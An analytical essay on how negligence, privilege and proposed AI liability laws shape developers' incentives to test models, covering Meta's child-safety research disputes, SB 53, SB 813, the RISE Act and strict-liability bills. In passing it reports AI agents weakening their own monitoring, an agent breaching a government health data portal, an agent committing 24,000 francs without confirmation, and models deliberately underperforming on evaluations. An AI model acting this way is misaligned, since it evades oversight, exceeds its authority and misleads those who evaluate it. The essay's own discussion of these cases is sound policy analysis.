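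Without the tests, the patients would have had no email to show the jury, but negligence law also holds a company responsible for what it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for decades sued American asbestos manufacturers. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their products affected such workers. A federal appeals court expected a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge of its product and to test it, so the lack of tests did not excuse them.

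That principle works best when a jury can tell what a test would have found. Doctors had published studies of asbestos disease for decades before *Borel*. With a new AI model, the developer may be the only one who could have run the test before release, and the patients have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have thought to run it.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. A test that costs 1 would find the flaw, and the developer could then fix it for 5. An unfixed flaw has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does harm worth 100. Testing the model and fixing any flaw therefore costs 1.5 on average. Skipping the test costs society 2 on average, because it leaves a 2% chance of the accident. Society is better off if the developer tests, but the developer compares 1.5 with what it expects to pay in court.

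| What the law punishes | Developer's expected cost of not testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| Only harm from flaws the developer actually knew about | 0 | No |
| Carelessness, with a 50% chance that the jury finds it should have known | 1 | No |
| Carelessness, with a 90% chance that the jury finds it should have known | 1.8 | Yes |
| Carelessness, with a 50% chance and tripled damages for avoiding the answer on purpose | 3 | Yes |

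With ordinary damages, the developer tests only if the chance of blame is above 75%. Test records make testing less attractive if they contain loose remarks that lawyers could quote in other lawsuits. If those remarks add an expected cost of 0.6, testing costs 2.1 in total, and with ordinary damages the developer would not test even if a jury were certain to blame it for an accident.

The example leaves out other reasons to test. A hacking test also shows how good a model is at programming, so a developer would probably run it anyway. The incentive not to test should be strongest for tests with no commercial use, such as a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier.

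An unclear duty makes this problem worse. If the law required a fixed list of tests, a developer could defend itself by showing that it had completed them. Under a duty of reasonable care, no set of results is certain to be enough, so the record protects the developer less but is just as useful to people suing it. But a clearer law can make the problem even worse. For websites not aimed at children, COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, applies only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. That standard is narrower than reasonable care and easier to plan around, and a company that wants to avoid the law does best by not finding out how old its users are.

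### Meta's lawyers and its child safety research

The best-documented case of lawyers shaping safety research comes from social media. In September 2025 six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had suppressed research on harm to children, mainly in its virtual reality products. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they said that after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies to "establish plausible deniability".

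That scrutiny followed a leak of Meta's own research on teenagers' mental health, so the company had just seen how such research could harm it. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* reports that Meta then suggested its researchers could write more vaguely, avoid terms such as "illegal", and involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, would protect their communications.

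Ten senators from both parties gave more detail in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025). They cited exhibits describing a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers reportedly could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to discussion of dieting or body image. When researchers asked why, legal staff reportedly cited regulatory and reputational concerns, including the company's wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform. If that is accurate, Meta's lawyers were responding to the clearest part of the law.

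The researchers then looked at reviews in Meta's own app store and found that Horizon, its virtual reality social platform, had the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia. A raw count doesn't allow for how many people used each app. Still, even without an internal study, a jury could decide from such reviews that Meta should have known about the problem.

These are allegations, although the researchers made them in sworn declarations. Jason Sattizahn, who studied virtual reality at Meta, has also said that his boss made him delete recordings of an interview with a teenager. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) rejected a Meta spokesperson's claim that the researchers had "stitched together" their material to fit a false narrative, and pointed to thousands of pages of documents. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose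 Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), a statement by the researchers' representatives, goes further and accuses Meta of doctoring findings.

Meta continued to do some safety research. The senators' letter cites several unflattering findings by Meta's own staff, including that 57.5% of teenagers on its headsets lied about their age. If the whistleblowers are right, Meta's lawyers mostly narrowed the questions and softened the answers, which is harder for outsiders to detect than a cancelled study.

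### Who may see the lawyers' advice

Judges have read some of the messages. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law, and during discovery Meta handed over four documents that it later tried to take back as privileged. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits.

Judge Yvonne Williams described the documents in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. In another, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign a study of teenagers' mental health because it posed a risk in pending lawsuits.

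Privilege does not protect advice that helps a client commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that this exception applied because the advice could obscure Meta's liability. She did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. She also rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up its privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company had buried research. Meta disputed the ruling, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

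Two California judges considered the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with Williams. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling, and *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge in Los Angeles held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

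The District's highest court refused in July 2026 to overturn Williams's order because she had made no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is lenient toward the judge, so the refusal doesn't mean the higher court would have ruled the same way.

The Los Angeles ruling helps a developer that wants to avoid an awkward test, because a lawyer who advises against running the test does not destroy anything. The people suing could still tell the jury that the company did not run the test, but they could not show the jury the lawyer's advice, which might be the best proof that the company avoided the answer on purpose. Without that advice, the tripled damages in the worked example would be very hard to win.

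The business groups behind the brief argue that lawyers must be able to give frank advice, and much of the advice they describe is harmless. For example, lawyers tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in their notes, because a jury may take one person's loose phrase for the company's conclusion. Privilege can also encourage testing, because recording an alarming result is less risky if researchers can discuss it with a lawyer in confidence. The groups add that companies already struggle with unclear law, and that unclear privilege makes even asking for help risky. Their argument is convincing when lawyers correct how researchers describe a finding, but much less so when lawyers decide what the company investigates.

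### What juries did with the research

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The trial judge let the verdict stand in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

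The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that, in the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect minors from sexual predators and for misleading the public about safety. Vanian (2026) concludes in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that a company's research on its own products can be used against it. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified before both juries, said the internal findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public.

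The two cases give companies different reasons to be careful. New Mexico's claim was partly about deception, and research does the most damage in a deception case when it contradicts what the company has told the public. A company can avoid that contradiction by publishing its findings, but also by saying nothing or not doing the research. The Los Angeles case was about harmful design, so publishing would not have removed the liability. But the documents that hurt Meta there included executives' plans for winning young users. A company cannot easily run a business without writing such plans down, and cutting back on safety research would not have kept them from the jury.

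In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, less than ten days into another trial. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limit teenagers' late-night access and daily use, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the states had accused Meta of hiding risks it knew about and of collecting data on children under 13 in breach of COPPA. If Meta was trying to avoid actual knowledge, that did not prevent the lawsuit. The judge who approved the deal also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

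An executive at another company could conclude from these cases that the company should examine safety more closely, or that it should write less down. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reports that the March verdicts were pushing companies to reassess the safety of their platforms, even though the law sets no exact design requirements. The companies may also be telling researchers to write less down, but they would not announce it.

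The same question already arises for Meta's AI products. The senators' letter mentions a company survey from as early as December 2023, in which parents asked for more controls on children's use of generative AI. If a family sued Meta over a chatbot, the family's lawyers would want that survey.

### Company frameworks since SB 53

Frontier developers, unlike social media companies, routinely publish the results of some of their own safety tests, and they promise in safety frameworks to act on those results. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to follow the frameworks they file under it and has banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both provisions give a company's lawyers a reason to soften its promises.

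Some companies had softened their promises before SB 53 became law. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed it, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google's February 2025 framework presented some security measures as recommendations to the whole industry, saying they would work only if other developers adopted them too. Competition explains both changes better than SB 53 does.

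In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on, that tests of dangerous capabilities were too ambiguous to settle how large the risk was, and that one company could hardly put the strongest safeguards in place without the rest of the industry. It did not cite liability as a reason.

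The timing still looks suspicious, but SB 53 probably didn't make the old pledge enforceable. Anthropic had published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic (2026) describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping the two documents separate lets the company promise more in the voluntary policy than the state can enforce, and drop those promises more easily. Three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a marked copy showing the changes.

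Anthropic now also publishes goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal to develop, by January 2027, its own way of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match everything that the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had found against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The company said it had "moderate confidence" and reported success in October, after comparing the method with several months of bounties.

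That goal is more specific than most of what is in companies' frameworks, and readers can check whether Anthropic met it. Anthropic's commitments have become clearer about the work it will do but looser about what happens if that work fails. Missing such a goal has no consequence, whereas under the old policy the company was supposed to stop if a safeguard was missing.

Looser wording did not always lead to looser conduct. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, sets out the company's voluntary actions alongside principles for legislation. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it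 at any time.

### What developers disclosed, and what they left out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of what AI companies publish about their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder with new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

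Unclear safety duties do not explain the scores well. Scores fell in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and none of the states' open-ended duties was ever in force. The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Copyright lawsuits and competition explain that secrecy more easily than fear of a safety duty does. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, although both are American companies that face the same negligence law.

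Some companies now also publish accounts of what went wrong. By Fortune's count, OpenAI had released 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. It kept publishing them after nine states sued it and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was demanding records from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including documents on safety incidents. On 20 October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing this suggests that avoiding written evidence was not its overriding concern.

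But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many it leaves out. They also can't rely on it to disclose incidents quickly. One of its agents breached an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September.

The commission's subpoenas may affect what companies record more than what they publish. A subpoena can reach an unpublished report, so a company gains little by keeping quiet about an incident its engineers have already written up, and more if they never write it up. Incident reporting laws create the opposite incentive, because a company that must report within days needs records good enough to know what happened.

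Companies also have reasons other than liability to hide safety information. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible because the evidence concerned how to make AI research more productive, but an outsider can't rule out legal caution, which would have led to the same redactions. METR could still state publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, so an evaluator with access can correct a company even when the public can't see the evidence.

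### People who test other companies' models

Outside researchers, who find many of the flaws that developers miss, aren't bound by the developers' safety duty but face unclear laws of their own. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards may not know whether either law applies.

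Traditional security researchers have had the same worry for decades. A working group convened by a US Commerce Department agency surveyed more than 400 of them for a 2016 report, and 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company before the public. Legal fear evidently did not stop most of them from reporting flaws, although people who had given up the work would have been unlikely to answer the survey.

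Researchers' legal risk has fallen somewhat since then. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it less clearly covers people who test a chatbot for racial bias, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI, partly because most of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over accounts, not from copyright law.

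A developer can stop a researcher from testing a hosted model by banning their account, without going to court. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour that would address both problems. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and followed disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts for it. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so the group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer independent appeals. A developer that already wants to know about flaws loses little by making this promise, but the reports are a burden to one that would rather not know, because a researcher's email is good evidence that the company knew about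 a flaw.

Researchers who want to report a flaw often can't work out how. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that developers had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, so a researcher who fears a lawsuit usually has to give her name. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

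Longpre and colleagues' tool, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers and agencies at once. She can also download the report without identifying herself or leaving a copy on a server, which reduces her exposure if she decides not to send it. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports. They say it doesn't settle researchers' liability and that safe harbours "remain essential".

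Laws on sexual images of children deter testing even though they are clear. Possessing such images can be a crime whatever the reason, and in many places that includes images made by AI. A researcher who tests whether an image generator can produce them may break the law if it does, and again if she attaches the images to her report. Few of the 12 systems warn researchers of this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs researchers to the appropriate authorities so that they don't submit it.

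## Can a duty be made clearer without becoming rigid?

Clearer wording helps developers who avoid lawful work because they can't be sure it is lawful. It doesn't solve every problem, since laws on sexual images of children leave researchers in little doubt about what is illegal and still stop useful tests. Legislators have tried several ways to assure developers that their work is lawful while keeping a general duty of care, and some now want to drop the question of care altogether.

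These devices differ in how early they let a careful developer out of a lawsuit. DuPont won every jaw-implant case that went to trial but paid heavily to defend itself, so a defence that works only at trial leaves developers with much of their fear of being sued.

### Presumptions for following a standard

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), since repealed, used a rebuttable presumption, which is an assumption that a court makes until someone brings evidence against it. The court had to presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer had complied with the section on developers and any rules the attorney general made. Parts of that section were concrete, such as the requirement that developers give their business customers a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful ones.

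For developers, the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mattered mainly through an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. This defence is separate from the presumption, though summaries of the law often tie the presumption to the framework. Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*, for instance, links the presumption to practices "closely aligned" with the framework. According to Colorado Capitol Watch, a company could use the defence if its programme complied with a recognised framework and it took specified steps to find and correct violations. The attorney general could recognise more frameworks by rule (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024) but did not have to, so a company choosing a framework in 2024 might have picked one that was never recognised.

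The main weakness is that the standard may be as vague as the duty. Under NIST's framework, an organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and documents the decision, but the framework doesn't set the amount. Two developers could accept very different risks of the same disaster and both follow the framework.

A rebuttable presumption that a developer took reasonable care also changes little for people who sue for negligence. They already have to prove carelessness, and evidence of carelessness can rebut the presumption. Its main value is to show the judge which precautions the legislature thought were enough.

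### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers whose products are used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Suppose a radiologist relies on a model that misses a tumour. Under the US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), the patient could not sue the developer if it had done the following:

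- published a model card before release, describing the training data, tests, intended uses and safeguards
- published the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety and a written reason for each one
- given professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations and failures
- updated these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure

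A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity only for harm that the missing update caused. Immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

This could end a lawsuit much earlier than a presumption could, because a judge can check published documents before trial. Some vagueness remains, since the model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". A patient's lawyer would also probably allege recklessness to keep the case going.

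Immunity also removes one reason for developers to write less down, because publishing an alarming finding no longer gives evidence to people who might sue. But the 30-day clock for a new failure starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that rarely looks for failures will rarely have to update anything.

The main drawback is that the patient can sue only the radiologist. A developer could also disclose that its model misses one small tumour in ten, leave the model unchanged and keep its immunity.

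### Certification by private bodies

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, initially offered strong protection from liability but ended up offering only weak protection. In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against anything short of intentional misconduct.

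*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of that version, gives the example of a company that noticed serious problems in its certified self-driving software but sent the cars out anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

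The certificate would not have removed the vagueness, because certifiers would have had to check that developers exercised "heightened care", a term the California Chamber of Commerce complained nobody had defined.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have given a certified developer only a presumption of reasonable care. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, dropped the presumption too. Under that text, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The factors in SB 1047 would have had the same status.

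Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, and developers choose whether to take part (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office). A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for the private auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. Developers may pay them market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

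The final law gives developers little added certainty. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the first version, had pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. An audit may still persuade a jury, but a company must first find a competent auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

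The bill's history shows a problem with any certificate. The more legal protection a certificate gives, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient certifier. If it gives almost none, certifiers have less reason to be lenient, but developers have less reason to hire them.

### Rules, advance opinions and time to correct mistakes

Legislators can write a general duty and let an agency fill in the details. Colorado's attorney general had the power to write rules on documentation, risk management and impact assessments. An agency can revise its rules more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, and it can consult engineers first. But until the rules arrive, companies have only the general duty to follow, and Europe had to postpone its high-risk duties when the technical standards came late.

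A regulator can also answer questions one at a time. The antitrust division of the US Justice Department does this through business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it would currently challenge a proposed plan. An AI developer could similarly ask whether a planned release was acceptable. But the developer would have to reveal its plans to get a letter, and the letter wouldn't stop injured people from suing.

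Officials also have reasons to be too cautious, since they would take the blame for a disastrous release and get little credit for a useful one. The village attorney's advice to Flipside's owner was cautious in this way. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed going beyond advice with a law that would require developers to submit frontier models to qualified third-party testers and would block the release of unsafe ones, much as aviation law does with aircraft. With approval, a developer would know it could release a model, although someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

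A cure period, which gives a company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty, works best when the company can undo the breach. Until 2030, Colorado's replacement law gives companies 60 days, which is enough to add a missing notice to a website but would not help after a release of open weights or a catastrophe.

### Strict liability

New Jersey's A5607 would make companies that provide chatbots liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps, and it applies to businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them. An Assembly committee advanced it in October 2026, and by mid-November it was pending in another.

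The bill follows a model law that the privacy group EPIC wrote with two consumer organisations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill based on the same model, would treat chatbots as products for strict liability.

EPIC (2026) defends strict liability on grounds of accountability and justice for people whom chatbots have harmed. Economic theory also supports it. In the earlier worked example, a strictly liable developer would pay for the whole expected harm, so its costs would match society's and it would choose moderate care, the best level. It would also run the safety test in the previous section's example, because it could not avoid liability by pleading ignorance.

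This clarity comes with exposure to liability, which would lead the developer of the free model in the worked example to withhold it. NetChoice (2026), which represents large technology companies, told Illinois legislators that AI systems are not products in the relevant sense and that fraud and negligence laws already reach bad actors. But laws that reach bad actors are little help to a victim who can't find the one responsible.

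Strict liability would not make it easier for juries to decide whether a chatbot caused a depressed teenager to harm himself after months of conversations. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give them a defence if they had made reasonable efforts. New Jersey legislators had both strict liability and a reasonable-efforts defence in committee at the same time.

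### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. A good receiver was cheap, but only one towing line routinely supplied them to its tugs. The owner could therefore say it had done what most of the industry did.

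Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that an entire industry's neglect of them is no excuse.

If a statute had given immunity to every tug owner who followed common practice, Hand would have had to rule the other way. His principle still holds under a rebuttable presumption or SB 813's final wording, because a jury can find that an approved practice was careless. It would not have held under the first version of SB 813. Keeping the principle means that a developer can follow every recognised standard and still lose, which is the uncertainty these devices were meant to reduce. Whether people want compliance to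 settle the case will depend on whether they trust the standards or expect the largest companies to shape them.

There is good reason to be suspicious of industry's role in setting AI safety standards. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety frameworks leave each developer to decide which risks are tolerable, and that laws requiring companies to follow their own frameworks reinforce this. Industry groups reply that outsiders lack practical knowledge, as TechNet complained about the first version of SB 813. The final law requires working groups to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Industry involvement in writing a standard is much less dangerous when a court can still find the standard inadequate.

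Minimum standards also tend to become maximums. The Senate committee's staff wrote that SB 1047 would have created a floor for AI governance, while SB 813 set a ceiling. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model predicts that any clear requirement will tend to become a maximum. A ceiling does little harm if legislators set it at the right level, but nobody knows what that level is for frontier models.

Fixed tests go out of date as well. SB 813's June 2026 draft would have made a state commission review its standards at least once a year. Assembly staff changed "annually" to "regularly" so that the commission would not be "in a constant state of review", although developers release major models far more often than once a year. A test can also fail because the model has changed in a way the test's designers did not expect, for example by deliberately performing badly when it detects an evaluation. A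 standard that lists goals instead of tests will last longer, but it gives developers less certainty.

### Can engineers define reasonable care?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Under Yao's standard, a reasonably careful developer would build an agent that did four things:

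- asked for confirmation before any step that was irreversible, legally or financially significant, or likely to affect other people
- showed the user its sources and how uncertain it was
- checked during long tasks that it was still pursuing the user's goal
- kept logs that nobody could secretly alter

A court could examine an agent's code, logs and interface to establish whether it had these features, which is far easier than judging whether its answers were reasonable. The features also give engineers something definite to build. But someone must still decide which steps are significant and how often to check, and an agent may have the features without them working. Yao concedes that users may start to approve confirmation requests automatically, and that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or real behaviour.

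The logging requirement addresses the problem of companies writing less down. Yao would let courts treat missing logs as evidence against whoever controlled the logging, so a company could not protect itself by recording nothing. This works only when a developer or business runs the agent or supplies its software, because someone who downloads a model's weights can build an agent without confirmation requests or logs.

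*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published by a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose models. Its minimum recommendations are that developers set limits on the risk they will accept, identify foreseeable misuse, look for dangerous capabilities by attacking their own models, and reduce risk by means such as independent audits or staged release. They should use the results to decide whether to go ahead.

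These steps are much more specific than "reasonable care", and a jury could at least ask whether a developer had taken each one. They also hold up better to change than a fixed test would, because they don't depend on a particular benchmark. The January 2025 version added guidance on models that deliberately underperform, but left guidance on agents for a future version.

The profile doesn't supply the number in Hand's formula. Developers have to set a threshold that prevents "unacceptable" risks, but someone would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable under the law. Yao's standard leaves that question open too. Technical definitions can show what a careful developer does, but legislators or courts have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

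### One open model under each device

Suppose five researchers at an American university train a model that converses fluently in many languages, and publish its weights with a paper. A stranger retrains it to pose as a bank's security department and uses it to trick 200 people into handing over $4 million. The police never find him, so the victims sue the university.

The university would probably win under ordinary negligence law. The victims lost only money, which courts often refuse to compensate in negligence cases, and the stranger could have used another open model. But the university would still have to pay lawyers, perhaps for years.

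| Device | Effect of the actual text | Effect if legislators extended it to this case |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption (Colorado's repealed law) | None, because it covered only discrimination | The university starts ahead, but the victims can bring evidence that the lab was careless |
| Immunity for disclosure (RISE Act) | None, because the stranger was not a licensed professional serving a client | The university probably gets out early if the lab kept its documents up to date |
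| Certification (SB 813) | The university can show the jury an audit, if the lab paid for one | Under the first version, it escapes only if the certificate covers the stranger's altered copy |
| Rules, opinions and cure periods (Colorado's current law) | None, because the law concerns decisions such as loans and hiring | A clear exemption or list of tests helps, but 60 days to correct a mistake does not |
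| Strict liability (A5607) | Unclear, because the lab published weights and the stranger built the chatbot | The university pays for the losses however careful the lab was |

Colorado's duty would have been a poor fit even for a discrimination case, since it covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", according to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*. If a legislature wrote a broader duty with a presumption attached, the lab might follow the Berkeley profile to qualify for the presumption. The victims' lawyers could then ask why the lab published everything at once when the profile mentions staged release.

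Disclosure would suit the lab best, because researchers already publish much of what the RISE Act requires. Keeping the documents current would be harder after the student who trained the model graduated. An audit would be expensive for a small lab, and a jury could disregard the evidence it produced. The auditor would also have examined the model before the stranger changed it.

An exemption for academic research, like New York's, would be even less burdensome. It makes sense for most academic models, but a university that published a model as capable as the best commercial ones would escape the safety checks required of a company with an equally capable model.

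Immunity and exemptions leave the victims with nobody to sue. Strict liability would let them sue the university, which could pay, if the law counted them as users and the lab as a provider. But a university that expected to pay for every fraud would probably never have let the lab publish the model. Withholding the model would have protected the 200 victims only if the stranger had no other model nearly as good.
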